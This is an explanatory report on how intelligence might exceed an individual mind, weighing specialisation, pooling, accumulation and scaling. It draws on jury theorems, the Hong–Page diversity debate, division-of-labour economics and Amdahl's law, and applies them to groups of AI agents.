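# How intelligence can exceed the limits of a single mind

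## The claim and the possible routes past one mind

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), by Imas, Koh and Legg, presents an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, and defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. By that measure, many organisations are more intelligent than any of their members. No single person could design and build an airliner or work out all of modern mathematics. Researchers disagree about how groups exceed the limits of a single mind and what else could. Some hold that intelligence has only ever done so through specialisation and coordination, with several minds knowing different things and working together. Others expect that larger AI models, more computing power or enhanced brains could do the same. The answer affects whether an AI laboratory should spend its next billion dollars on one larger model or on getting many copies of its present one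 to cooperate.

### What one person can hold and do

Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated its capacity at seven items, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the estimate to about four. Experts partly get around the limit by packing more into each item, so that a chess master remembers a cluster of pieces as one item.

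Thought and action are also slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much information people put through per second in tasks from typing to competitive memorising, and repeatedly got figures near 10 bits per second. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist delivers about 10 bits a second. The same typist types much more slowly when copying random letters. The record holder for memorising binary digits manages about 5 bits a second, and the record holder for packs of cards about 18. The highest rates in their table, for recognising objects, run from 30 to 50. The senses meanwhile take in about a billion bits a second.

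The figure of 10 bits covers only the distinctions that change the outcome of a task. In the example in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. They may well be right about movement, but the low figure still applies to deliberate thought, such as proving a theorem or planning a vaccination campaign.

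Ten bits a second over eighty years of sixteen-hour days comes to about two gigabytes. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that a person who finishes two books a week from the age of 8 to the age of 78 will have read 7,280 of them. The time a newcomer needs to reach the frontier of a research field varies too much for one figure, but the size of the field's literature gives some idea. *All intelligence is collective intelligence* (Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues, 2023) counted more than 100,000 articles and books with "collective intelligence" in the title. Reading five a day, every day, would take about 55 years. Nobody reads them all, and researchers reach the frontier by taking most of their own field on trust.

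In this report, an individual is a single reasoner with one continuous stream of memory and decision, such as a person or one running copy of an AI model. The individual limit is the most such a reasoner can achieve given its memory, speed, knowledge and time. Specialisation means that members of a group know or do different things. Coordination means dividing the work, passing information between members and combining the results.

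Coordination is hard for people partly because the slow channel that limits one person also limits what that person can pass on to others. Zheng and Meister give a figure of about 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) draws on psychology to describe three ways people reduce the difficulty, though they don't remove it: they understand what others intend, settle into roles, and build common ground so that they have less to explain. Imas and colleagues give three reasons why human organisations eventually lose productivity as they grow: attention and memory are finite, much of what people know is tacit and loses detail when summarised, and employees have their own careers to look after. Copies of one AI model might escape all three, since they can pass on their entire working state and pursue the same objective, but Imas and colleagues note that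 so far they still coordinate poorly.

### The claim

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) stated the claim boldly in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*. They argued against the picture of a "singularity" in which one machine improves itself to godlike power. In their view, each earlier intelligence explosion was "the emergence of a new, socially aggregated unit of cognition" and owed nothing to better individual brains.

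Evans and colleagues describe four steps in the history of intelligence. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved social intelligence into institutions that outlast the people in them. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the system "was functionally more intelligent than he was". Large language models are the latest step, because they are trained on the written output of human social life. Evans and colleagues infer from this that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and AI agents (models that use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal), not from one huge machine.

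The scribe is a good example of intelligence exceeding a single mind, because the grain office's scheme worked without anyone there needing to understand all of it. The primates are a weaker example. Evans and colleagues cite Robin Dunbar's hypothesis, which links the size of a species' social groups to the size of its neocortex. If that is right, social life made primates cleverer by giving them bigger brains, which is an improvement to individual minds. The essay is also only a few pages long and offers its history as a sketch, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

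In a friendly reply, the blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme (2026) points out that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as of collective intelligence, and asks whether the two might by now cancel out. Holme takes the falling returns to academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not scale well. Holme would also like people to stop reasoning about AI agents by analogy with human society, since the agents may not stay similar to people. This second objection is more damaging, because the inference from Sumer to AI agents is such an analogy.

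### A rival map

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas belong to a research team at Google. The most detailed rival account comes from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) asked how AI might go from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They place AGI at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

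Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for ASI. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must do so across virtually all domains and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because people with better tools achieve more and the human threshold would otherwise keep moving. Experts with unlimited technology could meet any standard by building an ASI and asking it. The definition also allows one ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues chose the high bar partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins, so reaching ASI in their sense would not by itself show which route had led there.

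They describe four pathways and do not rank them.

Scaling means more computing power, more data and larger models. Performance has often improved predictably as these grew, and scaling is the only pathway with a record that forecasters can fit a model to. It is unclear how far these improvements translate into new abilities. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails even in chess, where the big gains came from searching more cleverly.

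New algorithms could bring abrupt improvements, but nobody can forecast an invention.

Groups of AGI agents might form something like an automated corporation or a market, solving problems that no single agent could. Scientists have a poor understanding of how such abilities emerge from many interacting parts.

Recursive improvement means that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. This process could accelerate dramatically or slow to a stop, and there is no precedent for predicting which.

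The pathways overlap more than the list suggests. Running more copies of a model doesn't make any one copy more intelligent, so this kind of scaling helps only if the copies can organise themselves, which is the collective pathway. Recursive improvement is also a mixture, which Genewein and colleagues divide into changes to an AI's own code, the build-up of reusable knowledge, and a growing division of labour. They think the last two did most to raise human abilities in the recent past. Their example is Einstein, who needed the scientific texts of earlier generations, and other people to do the farming, to develop general relativity. Genewein and colleagues largely agree with Evans and colleagues about human history but are more cautious about AI. They write that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial and that the gains of AI groups often come from doing things in parallel.

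The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence that help to sort these possibilities. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, in the way that people are cleverer than other animals, not just quicker.

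Real cases mix the three forms. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 agents running for 88 hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel equated the effort with 4,000 years of full-time thought by one person, according to *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese account by 许超 (Xu Chao) of Patel's interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. Patel's figure is therefore right only if each agent also thought about nine times as fast as a person. But Brown, in the interview with Patel (2026), gave most of the credit to the strength of the underlying model and at most 10% to the use of many agents.

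### Six routes

Put together, the claim and its rivals yield six ways in which a system might get past an individual limit.

| Route | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Similar members tackle the same question and the group combines their answers | A flock of pigeons averages its members' sense of the way home |
| Specialisation | Members know or do different things, and coordinate | Programmers and writers produce a documented program |
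| Accumulation | Each generation starts from the knowledge and tools of the last | A student learns in a year the calculus that took centuries to develop |
| Faster thinking | The same reasoning takes less time | An AI model moves to faster chips |
| A larger or better individual | One reasoner gains memory, capacity or a better method | A bigger AI model; an enhanced brain |
| External tools | The reasoner hands part of the work to something outside itself | Pencil and paper; a calculator |

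Pooling and specialisation are easy to confuse because both need a group. A toy example from Imas and colleagues illustrates the difference. A programmer scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores 1 at coding and 9 at writing, and a product needs both skills. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which penalises weakness in either skill, so each person alone scores 1.8. Adding a second programmer to the first leaves competence at 1.8, while adding a writer instead raises it to 5. The numbers are assumed and prove nothing about real firms, but the example shows how combining different skills can raise competence when adding more people with the same skills does not.

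The group routes may not be really distinct from the others. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) explains pooling, division of labour and cultural learning in the same way: a group has more sensory information, memory, processing and possible actions than one of its members. If resources are what matter, then a group is one way of getting them, and a bigger brain or computer is another. The two are not fully equivalent, because a group's resources sit in separate bodies, and one pigeon cannot apply its brain directly to what another pigeon remembers. But a group can use strategies that no member could, and its memories can outlive every member.

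Among animals and people, that last advantage belongs to groups. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system can store its memory, copy it without loss and restore it later on another computer. A single AI could therefore, in principle, keep accumulating knowledge without teaching successors. Tools also blur the line between individual and group. A scholar working alone may use a library as a tool, but the library is the work of thousands of specialists over many generations. Whether the scholar's results are credited to tools, accumulation or specialisation depends partly on how one chooses to classify them, and advocates of the claim tend to choose the classification that supports it.

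### Three readings of the claim

The sentence "intelligence exceeds a single mind only through specialisation and coordination" can mean three things of very different strength.

On the historical reading, specialisation and coordination were the main routes in the past. Testing this means comparing them with accumulation, bigger brains and better tools, and a few exceptions would not refute it. On the observed reading, they are the only routes anyone has yet seen work, so one clear counterexample would refute it. On the strict reading, no other route is possible. History alone cannot establish this, because not having seen another route so far is weak evidence that none can exist. The strict reading needs an argument about what single reasoners can and cannot do.

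Evans and colleagues begin with the historical reading but move toward the strict one when they write that transformative intelligence "has and will continue to emerge" from social organisation. They support this step with a finding that some AI models reason better when they simulate a debate among several perspectives within one chain of thought. Genewein and colleagues in effect reject the strict reading. They see no fundamental theoretical barrier to reaching ASI with present methods, and their upper limit on intelligence, the ideal reasoner AIXI, is a single agent, though no computer could run it. However, while they doubt that AI will level off at about the human level, they commit to that view only for AI systems that work in groups.

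Whether the observed reading holds depends on whose limit is meant. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it plays all three better than any person. If the limit is a human's, AlphaZero is a counterexample, because it exceeds that limit as a single program with no division of labour. A team of engineers built it, which a defender of the claim might raise in reply, but the program chooses its moves without them.

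AlphaZero played badly at the start of training and improved because each version's games became training material for the next, a process that Genewein and colleagues class with cultural evolution. This is accumulation, so the claim still gets no support from specialisation. After training, a copy with fixed hardware and fixed thinking time has its own limit, which by definition it cannot exceed alone. Its owners can give it more computing power, which makes it a larger or faster individual, or they can add other reasoners. The question therefore changes from whether one mind can do it to which option makes better use of the same computing power, and AlphaZero's victories over people are irrelevant to that question.

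### Where an individual ends

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, and also the name of the field that studies it. Some researchers in the field measure groups much as psychologists measure people, using a proposed general score called the c factor. The standard view is that intelligence arises in groups as well as in individual brains. Falandays and colleagues find this view in Malone and Bernstein's *Handbook of Collective Intelligence* (2022).

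Falandays and colleagues think individual and collective intelligence are one phenomenon at different scales. Where a psychologist sees one person's intelligence, a neuroscientist may see interactions between brain regions, each made up of millions or billions of neurons. Their definition of collective intelligence requires only a group of individuals, some way for them to interact, and self-organisation that leads to behaviour that benefits the group. Ant colonies and brains both qualify, though the parts of a human brain have become exceptionally dependent on one another. Slime moulds live as single cells for part of their lives and then gather into something like one organism. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents a similar picture, in which signals between cells let an organism solve problems far beyond the abilities of any of its components, and cancer occurs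 when cells stop working as part of the whole.

This view is attractive as biology, but it makes the claim about single minds true by definition. If a brain is a collective of neurons, then a bigger brain is a bigger collective, and so is a larger AI model, which means nothing could count as a different route. Evans and colleagues come close to this view when they call human intelligence "already a collective property". Defining an individual as one continuous stream of memory and decision keeps the question open to evidence. By that definition, a brain counts as one individual however many cells it contains, and two people count as two.

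The line between one individual and several is not always clear. A model that stages a debate within a single chain of thought is still one individual. An agent can also start as one individual, become several by splitting into copies that each work on part of a problem, and become one again by merging their results.

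## Theory of what groups gain by pooling and dividing work

The theories of pooling and of divided work come from different fields. Pooling works best when members' mistakes are unrelated, while dividing the work is worthwhile when skills take a long time to learn and members can communicate easily.

### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest result in 1785. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that one member's being right tells us nothing about whether another is. It follows that the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty. (The proof uses odd numbers of voters, to avoid ties.)

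If 11 voters each independently have a 60% chance of being right, there is about a 75% chance that at least six of them, a majority, are right. With 101 voters, the chance of a correct majority rises to about 98%. The individual voters are no more accurate, but in a larger group the share of correct votes is more likely to be close to 60%, and therefore above half. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. It is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and 2% with 101.

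The assumption of independence rarely holds. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that they still share evidence, concepts and working conditions. A convincing liar in the witness box, for example, can mislead the whole jury. Suppose that in four cases out of five the evidence is sound and each juror is right 70% of the time, while in the fifth case it is misleading and each juror is right only 20% of the time. The average juror is still right 60% of the time. A jury of 11 is right in 74% of cases, almost as often as if its members were independent. But a jury of 101 is right in only 80%, compared with 98% for independent jurors, and a jury of a million does no better, because most jurors are wrong whenever the evidence is misleading.

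Theorists have tried to preserve the assumption of independence by treating each set of circumstances separately. If jurors have all heard the same lying witness, their remaining mistakes may well be unrelated. But those jurors are then more often wrong than right, so the assumption of competence fails instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible, but concludes that larger groups are still more reliable under better assumptions.

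### Averages and shared errors

When the answer is a number, a group can average its guesses. The social scientist Scott Page popularised an identity that describes what happens:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose three people guess that a 100-gram parcel weighs 80, 110 and 125 grams. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The mean guess is 105, and the squared distances from it are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350. The crowd's squared error is therefore 375 − 350 = 25, which matches the mean guess being 5 grams off. Here the crowd is more accurate than any of its members, but the identity guarantees only that its squared error is no larger than their average squared error.

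The two terms on the right of the identity depend on the same guesses, so a change that raises one usually raises the other. If the third person guesses 155 instead of 125, diversity rises from 350 to 950, but the average individual error rises from 375 to 1,175, so the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 225. People often misread the identity as a recipe for adding diversity, a mistake that Romaniega (2023) examines at length in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. More diversity is sure to reduce the crowd's error only between groups with the same average individual error, a condition that *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) also stresses while extending the identity to other measures of distance.

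The identity describes one set of guesses after the fact. To predict how much a larger group would help, one needs to know how the members' errors go together. Page gives the expected squared error of the crowd as the square of the members' average bias, plus their average variance divided by n, plus (n−1)/n times the average covariance between their errors. Averaging does nothing about a bias that everybody shares. If each member's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the covariance is ρσ², and the remaining terms give the variance of the average:

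σ²[(1−ρ)/n + ρ]

With ρ = 0 this is σ²/n, so a hundred members cut the variance to a hundredth. With any positive ρ, the first term in the bracket shrinks as members join, but the second stays the same. At ρ = 0.3 the variance can never fall below 0.3σ², which is what 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent members would achieve. Ten members are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones and a hundred to just under 3.3, so the extra ninety add the equivalent of about half an independent member.

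Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would have made the original ten worth 5.3 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper bounds on the value of dependent sources "tend to be remarkably low". The formula matters a great deal for copies of one AI model, because they learned from the same data. A later section reports the measured similarity of AI agents' errors.

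### Does diversity trump ability?

Besides averaging their finished answers, group members can improve on each other's work, and different methods may help with this in another way. Romaniega gives an example with four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, in rising order of quality. One solver can get from a to b and from c to d, but is stuck at b. Another can only get from b to c. Neither can get from a to d alone, but by taking turns they can go from a to b, then to c, then to d. A group that works this way gets stuck only at a solution that none of its members can improve.

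In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page drew a much stronger conclusion from this idea. They simulated a search among 2,000 solutions arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. There are 1,320 possible solvers, and a solver's score is the average value it reaches across all starting points. Group members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can find an improvement.

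Over Hong and Page's 50 trials, the ten solvers with the best individual scores averaged 92.6 as a group, while ten solvers picked at random averaged 94.5. The best solvers tended to use the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. When Hong and Page allowed steps of up to 20, the random group's lead grew from about 2 points to 2.6. When they kept the shorter steps and doubled the groups to twenty members, the lead shrank to 0.9 because twenty top solvers are more varied than ten.

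But the solvers differ very little in ability. In a typical run the best scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Choosing members at random instead of by score lowered the average individual score by only 1.5 points, so a modest gain from variety was enough to outweigh the loss. An employer whose applicants range from good to hopeless would lose much more ability by choosing at random.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem. It assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that some solver will move away from any solution that isn't the best, and that one solver is better than all the rest. If solvers are drawn at random, with repeats allowed, then with probability one there are group sizes for which a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger random draw. Page later wrote in a book that the claim was as true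 as 1 + 1 = 2.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails when two solutions have the same value, because solvers can satisfy the assumption about moving away by switching between them without improving. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes the theorem.

Thompson uses a die to show why the repaired theorem is trivial. Each face stands for one of six solvers. Rolling the die 50 times forms the random group, which will almost certainly contain all six. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 solvers will almost certainly give 50 copies of the single best one. In this model a copy starts where the last copy stopped and finds nothing new, so 50 copies do no better than one. The theorem compares all six solvers, including the best, with the best solver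 alone. By assumption, the six together always succeed and the best one sometimes fails. The theorem has no bearing on Hong and Page's question of whether an organisation should hire the 20 top scorers among 1,000 applicants or 20 applicants at random.

Thompson also objected that the simulation's random group won because it was random. Randomness often improves algorithms, and groups chosen for maximum diversity by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random group.

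Replies to the counterexample have had mixed success. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, proposed a tie-breaking rule. Romaniega answers that such a rule picks one of the two equal solutions but still doesn't lead anyone to the best one. Another reply is to assume that somebody can always improve on any solution short of the best, which is evidently what Hong and Page meant, but this makes the conclusion even more obvious.

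The defenders had a better answer to the claim that randomness, rather than diversity, explains the result. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argued that Thompson's case shows the need for a clearer measure of diversity. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation on 1,000 landscapes with groups of nine, and the random group won on 97.6% of them. They then used a fixed rule to build groups whose members' step lengths covered as many different numbers as possible. These groups significantly outperformed the random ones, which could not have happened if randomness were the explanation. Hong and Page's measure does not capture this kind of diversity, because it counts the same three numbers in a different order as maximally diverse.

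Grim and colleagues also found where the result stops holding. On a fully random landscape, doing well on one problem does not predict doing well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When they made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values, skill began to carry over from one landscape to another. The group of top scorers won narrowly once the randomly set points were on average more than about four places apart. A wider choice of step lengths shifted the advantage back toward the random group. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concluded that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability.

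Thompson and Romaniega are right about the theorem, which adds almost nothing to its assumptions. The simulation supports the narrower point that a team of top scorers can be a bad choice when they all know the same methods. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, attributes the gain in problem solving to tools that achieve more in combination than separately. But a single solver who knew all the tools could combine them too. In the four-solution example, one person who had learned both solvers' moves would get from a to d without help. The argument is incomplete without a reason why one person doesn't learn everything, and economists have given several.

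### Why people divide the work

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on through about 18 operations. Ten men could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith estimated that a man working alone could not have made 20 a day, and perhaps not even one.

Smith gave three reasons why dividing work raises output. A worker who repeats one operation gets better at it, loses no time changing jobs, and is more likely to think of a machine that does it. The gain of at least 240-fold probably overstates the effect of division alone, because Smith's solitary workers had no training in pin-making. A trained pin-maker with the same tools would have been a fairer comparison. Smith's reasons are more convincing than his figure, and none of them requires workers to start with different talents.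 He thought that a philosopher and a street porter differed mostly because of what they had spent their lives doing.

Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far people can divide work. In a village that buys ten pins a year, nobody can make a living from pinheads alone. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), thought that coordination costs often set a limit sooner. For example, a large city has many paediatricians, so a shortage of patients does not explain why they don't specialise further.

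In their model, a product requires many tasks, all of them essential, and a team of n identical workers shares them out equally. A worker with fewer tasks has more time to learn each one and more time to use what was learned. Output per worker therefore rises with the size of the team. Coordination costs rise too, because members misunderstand each other, shirk or hold up the rest. In a simple version, net output per worker is

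A·n^θ − c·n^β

where A grows with the general knowledge available, θ measures the gain from specialising, and c and β measure the cost of coordination. If β is larger than θ, costs eventually overtake gains and there is a best team size.

With A = 10, θ = ½, c = 1 and β = 1, one worker alone produces 9. Output per worker peaks at 25 in a team of 25 and falls to zero in a team of 100. These numbers are only illustrative, but the best team size is sensitive to them. Doubling A or halving c raises it from 25 to 100. Becker and Murphy therefore expected specialisation to increase as knowledge grows, and to make further knowledge more valuable in turn. The model leaves out tasks that must be done in sequence, a separate limit on parallel work that the next section covers.

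Becker and Murphy treat the cost of coordination as a single quantity. Luis Garicano, in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), examined one way to reduce it. Workers face both common and rare problems, and learning to solve either kind takes the same effort, so it is wasteful for everyone to learn to solve the rare ones. It is most efficient for workers to learn the common solutions and pass other problems up to a specialist, who passes on the ones that are harder still. The result is a pyramid, with few people at the top because few problems get that far.

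Suppose workers can solve 80% of the problems they meet, and a specialist can answer a question in a tenth of the time an ordinary job takes. Each worker then takes up 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the specialist's time, so one specialist can serve 50 workers. Only one person in 51 has to learn the rarer solutions, and that person uses them all day. Workers learn less and ask more when communication becomes easier, and do the opposite when learning becomes easier.

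Garicano's workers can pass on a problem in a short message. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* is about knowledge that is harder to send upward, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship has room in its hold. Thousands of people each hold a little of this knowledge, much of it goes out of date quickly, and a planner who collected it as statistics would lose the details that matter.

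Hayek argued that prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. In his example, tin becomes scarcer, either because a mine has failed or because someone has found a new use for the metal. Its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. People pass on information slowly, so it is useful that a single number can change thousands of decisions.

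Hayek's argument is not a proof, and prices can leave out important things, such as the smoke from a smelter. But it is still a problem for anyone who hopes that one very powerful mind could replace the market. However much computing power that mind had, it would also need observers everywhere, and fast connections to them, to learn such things as which machines are idle. A single AI with enough sensors might have both, so the obstacle is practical and depends on the cost of gathering and sending information.

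### Groups as computers

Pilgrim and colleagues, who trace all these gains to a group's greater resources, spell out what a group has of each.

| Resource | What a group has |
|---|---|
| Sensory information | Everything its members perceive, including overlaps |
| States | Every combination of the members' memories and locations, and the structure of the group |
| Processes | The members' own thinking, and the interactions between them |
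| Actions | Every combination of what the members can do |

A group can average its members' noisy observations of the same thing. When members observe different things, the group gets a wider field of view, as when many animals watch for predators. Members can also copy what others remember before they die, which makes cultural learning possible. Groups can divide labour because their members can take different actions at the same time, as when one hunter drives prey towards another waiting in ambush.

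Pilgrim and colleagues emphasise that a group's number of possible states grows exponentially with its size, because its members' possible states multiply. This is true of any memory, not just a group's. Doubling a computer's bits of memory, for example, squares its number of possible states. The count for a group also includes many combinations it can't use, because its memories are in separate heads.

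The framework therefore includes the difficulties of working in a group. Members have to act at the right time and place, put effort into communicating through channels that carry limited information, and combine the parts of a divided task. They may also want different things or leave the work to others. Some groups avoid this last problem. For example, a pigeon that flies home with the flock contributes its sense of direction whether it means to or not.

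Ants choosing a nest show that pooling judgments can improve a decision or make it worse. Scouts inspect possible sites and recruit others more vigorously to better ones, and the recruits assess the sites themselves. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, they start carrying the rest of the colony there. In experiments that Pilgrim and colleagues review, colonies did better than single ants when two sites were hard to tell apart, and they resisted a decoy site that led single ants into irrational choices. When the better site was obvious, single ants did better than colonies, in which a few early mistakes could set off rapid recruitment to the worse site.

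The framework organises known results well and shows how they are related. It is less useful for predicting the size of the gains, because it gives no general way to weigh the extra resources against the drawbacks. Its newest predictions are about reasoning. For example, a group might be able to consider two incompatible possibilities at once when each member can represent only one, though Pilgrim and colleagues call this speculative.

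### Where numbers are enough

Condorcet's jurors and the guessers in the averaging formula do not need to specialise. They can be equally able, use the same method and answer the same question, as long as their errors are not too strongly correlated. In practice, though, people who have read the same reports and learned the same method tend to make the same mistakes. Once a group has a handful of such members, adding one person with a different source of information helps it more than adding dozens like the rest.

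A group can gain an ability that its members lack individually, even when they all follow the same rule. Golden shiners are small fish that prefer the dark. Each swims faster where there is more light and stays close to the others, so the fish on the brighter side of a shoal overtake the rest and the whole shoal turns toward the shade. Simulations reproduce this with fish that sense only the light where they are and cannot tell which direction is darker. The fish have to be in different places, but none has a special role or skill. If steering a shoal counts as intelligence, this is evidence that intelligence can exceed a single mind without specialisation.

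Dividing work can also help without specialisation. Ten equally skilled painters finish a house sooner if each takes a different wall. Hong and Page's model excludes this gain because it assumes that copies of a solver can only repeat one another. Thompson objected that people would never behave that way. Romaniega asks whether someone trying to solve the Navier–Stokes problem should conjure up one copy of the mathematician Terence Tao or a hundred. Under Hong and Page's assumptions, the other 99 would be useless. OpenAI later put thousands of agents on that problem, and all but one would have been wasted if they had all repeated the same search.

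The relay from a to d, Garicano's hierarchy and Hayek's market do need members who know different things. In the relay and the hierarchy, this is because of the cost of learning. AI changes that cost, because once a model has learned something, its owner can copy the model almost for free. A hundred copies could all have the specialist's knowledge, which would remove much of Garicano's reason for a hierarchy. But copying a large model doesn't make it cheaper to run, so it could still save money to give routine problems to a small model and send only the hard ones to a large one.

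## Theory of what cannot be divided, and what one reasoner could do alone

Being able to copy specialists easily reduces the work of training them, but some steps still can't begin until others have finished, and members who share a task still have to tell each other what they have done.

### Waiting and talking

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, drew attention to the first cost in 1967, in an argument about computers with many processors. Suppose that a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence, and that N workers can share the rest perfectly. Compared with one worker, they finish faster by a factor of

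1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose one worker finishes a job in 100 hours, of which 10 are serial. Ten workers need 10 hours for the serial part and 9 for the rest, so they are 5.3 times as fast. A hundred workers need 10.9 hours and a thousand need 10.09. No number of workers can finish in less than 10 hours, so the speed-up never exceeds tenfold.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same formula to science. If AI did 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the work as a whole would go only about 65% faster.

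John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more computers usually take on bigger problems. Suppose the serial part takes 10 hours however big the job is. In 100 hours, a thousand workers can put 90,000 worker-hours into the part they share and finish a job about 900 times as large as one worker could in the same time. Amdahl's law severely limits how soon a group can finish a given job, such as developing one vaccine, but it matters much less for how much a group can take on, such as screening a million possible drugs.

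The second burden, communication, grows with the number of pairs. A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs, or 10 for five people, 1,225 for fifty and 499,500 for a thousand. Fred Brooks used this count in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. If every pair needs to talk for 15 minutes a week to stay informed, each member of a team of 50 spends about 12 hours a week talking. In a team of 161, talking takes up the whole 40-hour week.

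Large organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. A strict hierarchy of n people has only n−1 links. But if there are a thousand ordinary workers and each manager has ten subordinates, a message from one worker to another may take six steps, and it can lose detail at each one. AI agents could write to a shared file instead, but they would still have to read it, and a thousand agents that each write a page an hour produce a thousand pages an hour.

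### The return to numbers

Economists often summarize all such losses in one exponent, λ (lambda). N parallel workers achieve N^λ times as much as one worker in the same time, so λ = 1 means nothing is lost. Charles Jones used the exponent in a 1995 model of economic growth to account for researchers who duplicate each other's work. In large groups, small differences in λ greatly change how much the group achieves.

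| λ | What 1,000 workers achieve, relative to one | Effect of doubling the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 0.7 | About 126 times as much | 1.62 times as much |
| 0.5 | About 32 times as much | 1.41 times as much |

Researchers have begun to measure λ in swarms of AI agents, as a later section reports. Applying a value from a small group to a large one is risky. In the example of the 100-hour job, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, which gives a λ of 0.72. If λ stayed the same, a thousand workers would be 146 times as fast as one. They are only 9.9 times as fast, because λ falls to 0.24 between ten and a hundred workers and to 0.03 between a hundred and a thousand.

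In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) finds a similar mistake in the standard models of growth. They assume that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. A manufacturer who doubles every input can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a second copy of a research paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

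Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A field can therefore use only a limited amount of research effort at any moment. "Parallelization technology" raises that limit. Examples include a simulator good enough to test many changes to the factory at once, or software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

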